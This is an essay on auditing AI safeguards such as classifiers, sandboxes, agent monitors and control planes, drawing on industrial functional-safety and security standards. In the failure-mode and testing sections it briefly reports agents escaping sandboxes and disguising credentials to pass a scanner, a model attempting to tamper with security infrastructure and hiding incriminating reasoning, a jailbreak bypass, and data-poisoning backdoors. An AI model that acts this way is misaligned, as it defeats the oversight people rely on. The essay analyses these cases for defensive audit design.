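# Auditing and governing AI safeguards as critical security systems

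## What AI safeguard infrastructure is and what an audit of it would examine

AI safeguards are the technical and procedural measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. They include screening what people ask of a model, restricting what the model can reach, recording what it did, and bringing in a person who can stop it. Safeguard infrastructure means all the safeguards around a model, together with the software, staff, keys and logs that run them. An audit of that infrastructure systematically examines evidence against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Operators of nuclear plants, power grids and certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) have had their protective systems examined by outsiders for decades. AI developers undergo little such examination. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of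 the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that auditing in the full sense they define does not yet exist.

The importance of safeguards is easiest to see when a company releases the same model in two versions. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

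### A request from a user

When someone asks Fable 5 for help finding security flaws in a program, the service needs to know which account sent the request, because the account can determine which rules apply. Anthropic invites people whose legitimate defensive work triggers the safeguards on its Opus models to apply to a Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model, GPT-6 Astra, that refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

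An input classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise harmful requests, then checks the request. Anthropic deliberately sets it to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look clearly safe get past. If the classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, which in June was Claude Opus 4.8. Otherwise it reaches Fable 5, whose own training leads it to decline dangerous tasks. Anthropic gives developers separate labels for classifier blocks and refusals by the model. An auditor would want that separation, since a combined refusal rate would hide which layer stopped the requests. A classifier also checks the answer for harmful content.

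Review and enforcement after use depend on logs. Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and the company can revoke access, according to a copy of OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* on a news-aggregation site.

### An action by an internal agent

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools that run code, read files, or send network requests. Developers run agents internally on their own research, often with no outside user. Suppose one of these agents tries to fetch a file from the internet during a training run.

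Tool permissions apply before the fetch happens. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose pairing each agent with a "sidecar", a separate program through which all its outside actions must pass. The sidecar intercepts each request and sends it to one of two checks. Fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations, settle the clear cases. When the answer depends on purpose or context, a context engine gathers the agent's task, permissions and recent actions, then decides whether to allow, deny or modify the request or escalate it to a human. The sidecar enforces and records the decision. This is a reference design, and they concede that an attacker could feed the context engine false information.

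OpenAI says it tightened its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents execute code, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It also added network controls meant to prevent a single compromised component from opening a route to the internet by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragments of text a model produces one at a time). They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams, who are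 expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

A human must decide whether to shut the agent down by a deadline. If both periods run their full length, the agent has an hour before that deadline. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier episode in which an internal agent took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox and post its results publicly on GitHub. When customers use Astra, OpenAI's monitor automatically stops suspicious activity, and some users may then review the action and let it continue.

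### The control plane

The control plane is the part of the infrastructure that sets, distributes and changes the rules that all of these checks enforce. The classifiers, sidecars and sandboxes are enforcement points. Tran and colleagues borrow this separation from computer networking, where a central controller writes the policy and simple switches apply it. Their control plane takes no part in individual decisions, and the agents cannot reach it.

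Anthropic made one such change through a control plane in August 2026. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and asked experts for comments. They then built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update changed which content was blocked for every user without changing the path a request takes.

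An auditor who tested the biology classifier in July would now have an accurate report on a classifier no longer in use. For the findings to last, the auditor also has to examine the control plane: who can change a rule, who approved this change, what tests came before it, and whether the version in production is the approved one. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, an undated guide from the American research institute RAND, lists change management among the controls needed in all four phases of a system's life, from design to operation. The guide lists runtime monitoring only for deployment and operation. That looks too narrow now, since OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools during reinforcement-learning training (training by reward) or evaluations.

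### How a safeguard fails

Seven kinds of failure matter to an auditor. Examples below without a named source are hypothetical.

- The safeguard is absent. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training and inference run that used tools.
- It has a bad design. One agent at OpenAI ran into a scanner that blocked login credentials, so it split the credential into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it at run time. The scanner did what its designers built it to do.
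- It has the wrong configuration. An engineer changes the routing for a small group of users, and their requests no longer pass through the classifier. Brundage and colleagues call this sort of thing configuration drift: the model is identical, the risk is different.
- It silently stops. A software update breaks the feed to a monitor, which then raises no alerts, exactly as on a quiet day. A monitor can also lose some of its power while running normally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check.
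- An insider switches it off. A researcher with a deadline disables monitoring on one run. The motive is easy to imagine, because OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work consumes.
- Someone outside, or the model itself, tampers with it. An intruder with a stolen password could rewrite a block list. As for models, OpenAI set very hard hacking tasks with production safeguards off and watched for attempts on the surrounding security infrastructure: GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 56% of tests, Astra in none.
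- Staff ignore it. The alert fires, but the engineer on call has closed forty false alarms this week and closes this one too.

### What the words mean, and the three questions

People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI system, but an audit differs from evaluation, inspection, certification and accreditation. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. An evaluator of the classifier for cyber requests, for example, might send it a thousand known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model or its safeguards) and count how many get through. An inspector checks whether the classifier meets a specific requirement at a given time, such as being on at every entry point with the approved threshold. An auditor starts with written criteria, such as that every request must pass through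 the classifier and that nobody may alter it without a colleague's approval. The auditor then gathers records, test results and interviews and reports whether the company met those criteria. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the classifier, or the process for running it, meets a published standard. Accreditation is an authority's recognition that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent and independent. Audits vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor had to take on trust.

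Auditors check whether a safeguard is adequately designed, whether it is installed as designed, and whether it worked throughout the audit period. OpenAI's rule about pausing agents is specific enough to check in these three ways.

The design is adequate if a pause at the end of those 30 minutes would come soon enough to prevent the harm. To judge that, an auditor needs a theory of what an agent could do in the meantime and some attacks to test it. To find out whether the company installed the rule as designed, the auditor would check that the monitor covers every run in scope, that pages reach all the teams, and that whoever answers at three in the morning has the authority and the means to stop the run. To test operating effectiveness, meaning whether the rule worked throughout the period, the auditor would pull every top-priority alert over several months, count how many ended on time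 in a pause or a documented false alarm, and look for hours when the monitor was down.

Most published evidence concerns how safeguards are designed. When OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running agents, it replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. These results are useful, though OpenAI graded its own misses and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. They also do not show whether the monitor was running on any particular day two months later.

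The level of an audit also limits which questions it can answer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes audits of models, systems and governance. According to the paper, a system-level audit can establish whether a company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance audit, which relies on interviews and documents, is cheaper but cannot validate a classifier. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) classifies audits by target instead, with types that include functional, operational, security and compliance audits. A safeguard audit would need at least the operational part, which includes logging and data pipelines, and the security part, which includes deliberate attempts to get past the controls.

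### Why testing the model is not enough

Most outside testing of frontier models has had a different purpose from a safeguard audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside work into independent evaluations of capabilities and risks, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. For GPT-5, outside groups examined long-running autonomy, deception and offensive hacking, among other things. Testers in cybersecurity and biology received the model both with and without its safeguards, because safeguards interfere with measuring the model's underlying capabilities.

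A safeguard auditor assumes that the model has a dangerous capability and examines what the surrounding safeguards let through. A safeguard is also messier to examine than a saved version of a model, which stays the same during testing, because it includes settings, other software and the people on call, any of which can change overnight. The auditor therefore needs access records and configuration histories, since prompts and answers alone will not show, for example, who had permission to disable a monitor last month.

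In a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of mitigations and platform-level controls were comparatively rare, and that most assessments were one-off snapshots. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, still lists third-party assessment of implemented safeguards as an open problem and notes that companies may lack an incentive to grant the access it requires.

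### Should safeguards count as critical systems?

The argument for treating safeguards as critical security systems starts with the dangerous capabilities they restrict. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Both companies relied on safeguards to justify releasing these models widely.

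Failures can also go unnoticed, because a harmful request that gets past the classifier looks in the log like any other request it allowed. Users complain when their harmless questions are blocked, so developers hear much more about safeguards that are too strict than about ones that are too loose. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for looking for harmful requests that got through. In June 2026, a report by researchers at Amazon revealed one bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that it exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Even so, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users until 1 July.

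The main doubt is whether methods made for power stations fit AI safeguards, which are statistical. After retraining, Anthropic's classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. These rates are for attacks the developers already knew about. Engineers can estimate how fast a relief valve wears out, but a valve doesn't face people trying thousands of new ways to defeat it, as AI safeguards do. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

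The safeguards also change often. Fable 5 launched on 9 June and had a retrained cyber classifier by the end of that month. It had a rewritten biology classifier by 7 August and a successor on 1 September. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's safety documentation 26 days after launch to cover a new line of always-on agents built on the model.

AI safeguards lack settled standards. Anthropic wrote in June that the industry had no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on what OpenAI calls "emerging" standards, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for listing only "potential safeguards" without explicitly committing to implement them. Without that commitment, an auditor cannot hold the company to implementing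 the safeguards it lists.

This doubt is serious, but it applies mostly to whether the design is adequate. Even if a classifier is imperfect, an auditor can check the records to see whether a monitor covered every run, whether staff answered alerts on time and whether someone approved a change before it went live. Frequent change is, if anything, a reason to audit the control plane, since the procedure for changing a classifier should outlast any one version. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* similarly argues that findings about systems stay valid longer than findings about models, because infrastructure changes by deliberate decision while models face continuous adversarial pressure.

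The criteria are harder to set. For now an auditor could hold a developer to its own written rules, such as the 30-minute pause, although a company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. An auditor also cannot tell from records alone whether blocking 99% of a known attack is good enough, because somebody has to decide how often a safeguard may fail.

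## How reliable a safeguard must be

Before choosing any equipment, engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants decide how often a safeguard may fail. They follow IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard on functional safety, or IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Ladkin (2008) reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether an operator has reduced risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

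### From a hazard to a required reliability

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong with the equipment, estimate how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do without protection, and compare the result with the risk they are prepared to tolerate. Protective measures must reduce the risk to that level. Some are mechanical, such as a relief valve, and others are electronic, such as a sensor and controller that shut off a pump. How much of the risk reduction an electronic function must provide determines its safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability.

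*Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, a guide from the industrial controls maker Omron, gives the calculation for a function that seldom has to act. Engineers divide the tolerable rate of harmful events by the rate of demands, which are the occasions when the function has to act. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in five years, and the operator will tolerate a rupture once in a thousand years. The shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 200, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

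The answer depends entirely on those two starting figures, and IEC supplies neither. The draft of the third edition's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), leaves the choice of SIL to people with detailed knowledge of the industry. But IEC doesn't allow anyone to claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands for a single protective system, or fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours of continuous use, because it considers this the best that fairly complex systems can achieve at present.

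An independent functional safety assessor then judges whether the system achieves the safety it needs, and an independent functional safety audit examines whether staff followed the procedures. The draft sets minimum levels of independence for both, and separately for the people who verify and validate the design along the way. IEC does not certify anything itself. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the technology consultancy Gofore, manufacturers often bring in outside organisations such as the German TÜVs to assess components.

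### Which band fits a classifier

IEC 61508 has two scales, one for functions that face at most one demand a year and one for functions that face more. The manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives that dividing line in a product manual. The table's figures for rare demands come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training workshop by The 61508 Association, an industry group, and those for frequent demands come from PR electronics, another manufacturer.

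| Level | Rare demands: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | one per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | one per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | one per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

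A classifier that screens every request belongs on the frequent scale, because a public model surely receives more than one harmful request a year. Harmless requests don't count as demands, since the classifier has nothing to stop. An emergency procedure for taking a whole model offline might belong on the rare scale if staff need it less than once a year.

A safeguard's rating depends heavily on which scale is used. Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked a known bypass of Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, which would be SIL 2 on the scale in the middle column. But a service that receives dangerous requests every day belongs on the frequent scale. If it receives ten seriously dangerous requests a day and its classifier misses 1% of them, one gets through every ten days on average. Even the least strict limit for SIL 1 on that scale allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about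 eleven years. To meet it, the classifier could miss at most about one dangerous request in 42,000.

That comparison somewhat overstates the risk from the classifier's misses, because other barriers can still prevent a catastrophe. The model may refuse anyway, a second classifier may catch the answer, and the user may lack the skill or materials to act on it. A proper analysis would assign each barrier a share of the risk reduction. It would also have to estimate how many dangerous requests arrive, including those that get through unnoticed.

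### Failures that stay hidden until a test

Engineers deal with silent failures, such as a broken monitoring feed, through proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal a fault before the safeguard is needed. Suppose a feed silently fails at a constant rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of T hours and repair it at once. The chance that it has already failed grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. The average over the interval is therefore:

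average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

A feed with a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour fails about once in eleven years. If it is tested every 90 days (2,160 hours), the average chance that it is down when needed is 0.00001 × 2,160 / 2 = 0.0108, or about 1.1%. With weekly tests (every 168 hours), the chance is about 0.08%. On the scale for rare demands, the same feed falls in SIL 1 with 90-day tests and SIL 3 with weekly tests.

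The result also gives the share of time the feed is down without anyone knowing. Harmful actions during that time go unseen, so the result is useful even for a monitor that faces frequent demands. The next table compares different test arrangements for the same feed, leaving out repair time.

| Arrangement | Average share of time blind | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complete test every 90 days | 1.1% | 95 |
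| Complete test every week | 0.08% | 7 |
| Weekly test that finds 90% of failures, complete test once a year | 0.51% | 45 |
| Complete test every 90 days, plus an alarm that reveals 90% of failures at once | 0.11% | 9 |

In the third row, the test cannot find a tenth of failures, and these account for most of the blind time. For example, a weekly check might confirm that data is arriving from the main cluster but overlook a cluster that joined last month. The automatic alarm in the last row is nearly as effective as weekly testing, which suggests that a developer should build one before deciding on the test schedule.

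The 61508 Association shows the same effect with the example of a plant system that shuts off the flow when pressure gets too high. Two of its three sensors must agree, a controller makes the decision, and either of two valves can stop the flow. If yearly tests find every fault, the system reduces risk by a factor of 717. With more realistic tests, the factor drops to 295. The valve test, for instance, covers only 85% of failures, because staff time the valve and watch it close but do not check it for internal leaks.

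The failure probabilities of the sensors, controller and valves add up, and the valves contribute about four-fifths of the total in that calculation. In a system for monitoring AI agents, the final component is often a person who has to pause the agent. If the engineer on call misses one alert in twenty, the system fails at least 5% of the time when it is needed, however often anyone tests the monitoring feed. The IEC standard accepts that a person can form part of a safety system but does not cover the human role in detail.

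The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for software because feeds tend to break when someone changes something. A developer would have to estimate the rate from its own record of outages, and should run the proof test after every relevant update as well as on a regular schedule. The reasoning about hidden time still holds. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average, whatever caused it.

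### Layers that miss the same things

Developers usually respond to doubts about one classifier by adding another. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, both miss only 5% × 5% = 0.25%. But independence is a strong assumption, because a single cause can disable several safeguards at once. Engineers allow for these common-cause failures with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that the layers share.

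Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, and a tenth of those misses are shared, so both layers miss the same 0.5% of requests for the same reason. The remaining 4.5% in each layer coincide by chance in about 0.20% of requests, which brings the joint miss rate to about 0.70%. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, about 700 get through, compared with 250 if the layers failed independently.

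A third layer helps little if it has the same blind spot as the first two. If each layer misses 5% of cases and all the misses are independent, adding a third layer cuts the joint miss rate from 0.25% to about 0.01%. If a tenth of each layer's misses are shared by all layers, the rate falls only from 0.70% to 0.51%, because the shared 0.5% gets past every layer. If half the misses are shared, two layers let through about 2.6%, roughly half as much as one layer.

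In the 61508 Association's example of two valves, shared faults likewise account for most of the chance that both fail together, about nine-tenths with a beta factor of 10% and the example's other inputs. The Association says engineers typically adopt the most cautious beta factor without properly evaluating it. Other engineers use the *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The handbook includes a model of common-cause failures in larger groups of redundant components. The next edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC (2026).

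An AI developer could measure the overlap by sending the same harmful requests through each layer separately and counting those that both miss. The one-tenth above is only an illustration, and the real figure could well be higher. Two classifiers that share a base model, training examples and written rules may well miss requests with the same obscure language or disguised phrasing. A layer that works differently, such as a network rule that doesn't depend on what the request means, should share fewer misses with them.

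The control plane can also be a common cause of failure. If one faulty update can change the rules for every classifier at once, the beta factor for that kind of failure is 100%, and adding layers does not protect against it.

### Random faults and systematic faults

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that misses are random, like failures from wear. A pressure sensor fails when a component degrades. Engineers can't predict when one particular sensor will fail, but they can count failures across thousands of them and calculate a rate. A classifier's misses are not caused by wear, and the same version with the same settings will probably miss the same request tomorrow, as will every copy of it.

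That makes the miss a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI, *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024), defines this as a failure that follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the production process, the operating procedures or another relevant factor. A proof test can show that a classifier is switched on, but a repair that returns it to its original state also restores its blind spots.

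A measured miss rate is still useful for describing how a classifier performs on a certain mix of requests, and that mix may be fairly stable for ordinary users who stray into restricted subjects. But an attacker chooses the requests. If each reworded request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 200 versions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. The 1% no longer matters after that, because the attacker can reuse the successful version and share it with others. Developers can make this search harder by suspending accounts after repeated blocks, but then the useful measure is how much effort a bypass takes and how long it keeps working, which calls for red-team testing.

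Attackers also change the calculation for several layers. Someone typing at random will rarely send one of the 0.70% of requests that get past both classifiers, but an attacker searches for them, so extra layers don't multiply protection as the simple calculation suggests. They are still worth having because they can make the search longer and give monitors more failed attempts to notice.

### How the standards treat faults in software

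Conventional software has the same difficulty, since code does not wear out either. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", so it sets requirements for how developers make the software. If they satisfy all the requirements for a given level, they may claim that the safety function meets the numerical target. For software, then, a SIL reflects confidence in careful work rather than a measured failure rate, such as one in a thousand.

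The requirements get stricter as the level rises. BSI, the British standards body, outlines the software part of the draft in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Under this outline, developers choose techniques according to the required "systematic capability", a grade for how far their methods justify confidence that the software is free of systematic faults. According to IEC (2026), the new edition adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. It also moves the analysis of possible software failures to the architecture design stage and sets new requirements for the tools engineers use.

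Much of an AI safeguard is conventional software, so all this applies to it fairly directly. Code routes each request to a classifier, fixed rules determine which websites an agent may contact, and a logging system stores the results. Regression tests could catch the engineer's change that lets a small group of users bypass the classifier. The requirement for tools is also useful for the classifier itself, because a mistake in the program that labels training examples can end up in the finished classifier.

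The weak point is the assumption that good process leads to few faults. IEC bases its requirements on "experience and judgement" from industry, which has used computers in protective systems for decades. Developers of AI safeguards have no comparable record showing which training methods prevent dangerous misses. A team could complete every document on a demanding checklist and still know very little about its classifier's real miss rate. Independent assessors help only if they can run their own tests, since otherwise they are checking the same documents.

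### What the standards bodies have done about AI

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found that the functional safety standards of the time did not recommend AI in safety functions, and that no technical document gave concrete requirements for systems that used it. The 2024 technical report, TR 5469, filled part of that gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements for developers to meet.

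For the first use, ISO/IEC write that it is hard to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do and to guarantee their performance. The problems they list for testers include limited test coverage and the lack of a specification written in advance. Safeguards also lack a complete specification, because nobody can list every request that would help someone build a weapon, and a written constitution for a classifier only narrows the gap. ISO/IEC also warn that continuous improvement undermines earlier tests as a model's behaviour moves away from what testers examined. This applies to a classifier that its developer retrains every few weeks.

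The suggested remedies include redundancy with diverse components and a supervising function that keeps the AI within fixed limits. The supervisor seems especially promising for AI agents. A rule that cuts off all network access from a training cluster has a short specification, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a classifier that interprets an agent's intentions. Such a rule can still fail, as OpenAI learned when one of its agents found a hole in a sandbox, but the software standards were written to prevent that kind of fault.

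A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the descriptions into requirements. The German standards body DIN says in *Artificial intelligence*, its summary of Part 1, that the document will set requirements on processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The proposal published by BSI also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application.

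The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into three classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands and to class II only together with the unfinished TS 22440 series. It does not cover class III software, although a developer may still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it. TR 5469 uses such classes to show how far AI technology could comply with existing safety standards. A language-model classifier probably falls outside class I, because nobody can specify much of its behaviour in advance, so a developer could not claim a SIL for it under the draft without TS 22440.

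Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 edition remains current for now. Gofore expects the new edition to make only limited provision for AI, and thinks the subject will be ready at about the time a reliable app can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Gofore also leaves open how much statistical testing of AI software is enough, which a classifier's developer would need to know before claiming any reliability figure.

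### Which parts carry over

AI developers could adopt much of this without claiming a SIL. The most useful step is the first, working backwards from a tolerable frequency of harm. Suppose a service expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, its classifier stops 99% of them, and later barriers stop nine in ten of the rest. One attempt a year then succeeds. These figures are invented, and a real developer's would be uncertain, but people could at least debate whether one success a year is acceptable. They couldn't do that if they knew only that the classifier blocks 99% of attempts. IEC leaves such choices to each industry, and AI safeguards would need an equivalent of IEC 61511 to settle them.

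The proof-test calculation also applies to the feeds, alarms, log storage and shutdown switches around the classifier. A developer could set a maximum share of blind time for each, choose test intervals to meet it, and show an auditor the test records. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes related measurements as evidence for functional safety analysis, including how often agents take unsafe actions and whether people can interrupt them. Repeatedly trying to stop a running agent would fit this approach well, provided the test conditions resemble the emergencies in which staff would need to stop it.

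Common-cause analysis also applies to AI safeguards, mainly as a reason to distrust a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying the rates of individual safeguards until someone has measured how often they fail together. The rules on software changes and the principle that assessors need a set minimum of independence apply as well. But the safety integrity level (SIL) bands do not yet fit a learned classifier. A developer can report its classifier's miss rate on a named set of attacks, with the date and version, but should not convert that rate into a SIL.

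The largest omission in IEC 61508 is how to defend against deliberate attack. The standard requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in their hazard analysis, and the IEC calls protection essential wherever such a threat is reasonably foreseeable. But it refers engineers to separate security standards, such as IEC 62443, for the defences themselves.

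## Protecting the safeguards from tampering

Computer security has long dealt with the deliberate attacks that IEC 61508 leaves to other standards. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel advising the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the system that is supposed to restrict him. An AI agent that works against its restrictions is in much the same position, since it already has an account and can run code.

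### The reference monitor

The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt a program makes to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson required that the system always invoke this mechanism, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

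Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

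For an AI safeguard, "always invoked" means covering every route to the model, including the public app, the programming interface, internal tools, evaluations and training runs. Companies will want exceptions, but under Anderson's rule, any program that skips the check becomes part of the security machinery, so it must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An unmonitored training run can't meet that standard, because its purpose is to change how a model behaves and nobody knows the result in advance.

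Attackers can tamper with a classifier through its training data, as well as through its code, settings or keys. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoored classifier could pass every routine test and still let through any request that contains the trigger. A digital signature on the classifier's file wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because it proves only that the file is the one the company approved.

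A neural-network classifier cannot meet the condition of being small enough to verify. One built on a language model typically has billions of learned parameters, which a reviewer can't read as rules. Nobody can test every possible request either. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small networks, for example that tiny changes to an image won't change its label. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, and safeguard classifiers don't have one.

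Attacking the classifier is a poor substitute for verifying it. Anderson pointed out that when hired attackers fail to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

In practice, the classifier should be separate from the gate that enforces its decision. The gate can be a short program that holds each request until the classifier returns a verdict, then releases or blocks the request. Engineers have a realistic chance of verifying that no request bypasses the gate and that the gate releases nothing without a verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, so an auditor could reach a firm conclusion about the gate but only a statistical one about the classifier.

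Anderson also thought that computers of the time could safely let users look things up, but not write programs. Something similar probably holds for AI. A model that only answers questions has far fewer ways to attack its safeguards than an agent that writes and runs code, so taking tools away from a model may improve security more than improving the classifier that monitors it.

The reference monitor depends on physical security, working hardware and correct identification of users, which Anderson left to other measures. Security standards cover these in three main ways: binding rules for important assets, security levels based on the strength of the attacker, and certificates for individual components.

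### Grading assets by the effect of their loss

Grid operators in North America must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, security rules set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the United States, a federal regulator approves the standards, and a violation can cost more than a million dollars a day.

An operator starts by identifying the computer systems whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. It must include systems that have backups. It then grades each system by how much of the grid depends on it. Systems that run the largest control centres are high-impact, those that could disable 1,500 megawatts of generation at a single power plant are medium-impact, and the rest are low-impact.

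Operators' duties depend on the system's grade. For high-impact systems, operators must authorise every change to the recorded configuration, look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, and test their recovery plans at least every 15 months. Auditors from regional bodies check dated records such as change approvals, access lists and test reports. They audit the operators with the most important grid-wide roles at least every three years.

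These rules have weaknesses. Operators grade their own assets, and low-impact sites have much lighter duties even though an attacker could disable many of them at once. Auditors also rely heavily on records, so an operator with complete paperwork and mediocre defences may pass.

The grading method would suit AI safeguards. A developer could ask which components, if lost or misused, would let someone cause serious harm before staff could respond. OpenAI's procedure for pausing an agent can take an hour, so an hour would be a sensible cut-off there. The service that distributes rules, the keys that sign them and the switch that stops agents would be high-impact, while a dashboard of weekly statistics would be low-impact. Ignoring backups when grading a component is also wise, because a backup classifier may share the first one's blind spots.

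### Levels defined by the attacker

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the threat a system should withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to a highly motivated attacker with specialist skills and extensive resources at level 4. These levels are separate from the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

Under IEC 62443, engineers divide a plant into zones, such as the office network and the emergency shutdown system, set a target security level for each, and compare it with the level the installed system achieves. The evidence includes risk assessments, network designs, test results and component certificates. The standard has no single audit cycle, so plant owners and certification schemes set their own. Its main weakness is that the levels describe attackers in words and don't measure the chance of stopping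 them. A component capable of level 3 can also sit in a badly configured zone that achieves only level 1.

RAND proposed a similar scale for AI in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Its five levels are defined by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs at SL1, through professional criminals and insiders, to the most capable states' highest-priority operations at SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level. But the scale was designed to prevent theft. Banerjee and Aarne write that no equivalent framework exists for integrity, which means keeping an AI system free of secret or unauthorised changes. Auditors of safeguards need one, because an attacker can disable a classifier without stealing anything.

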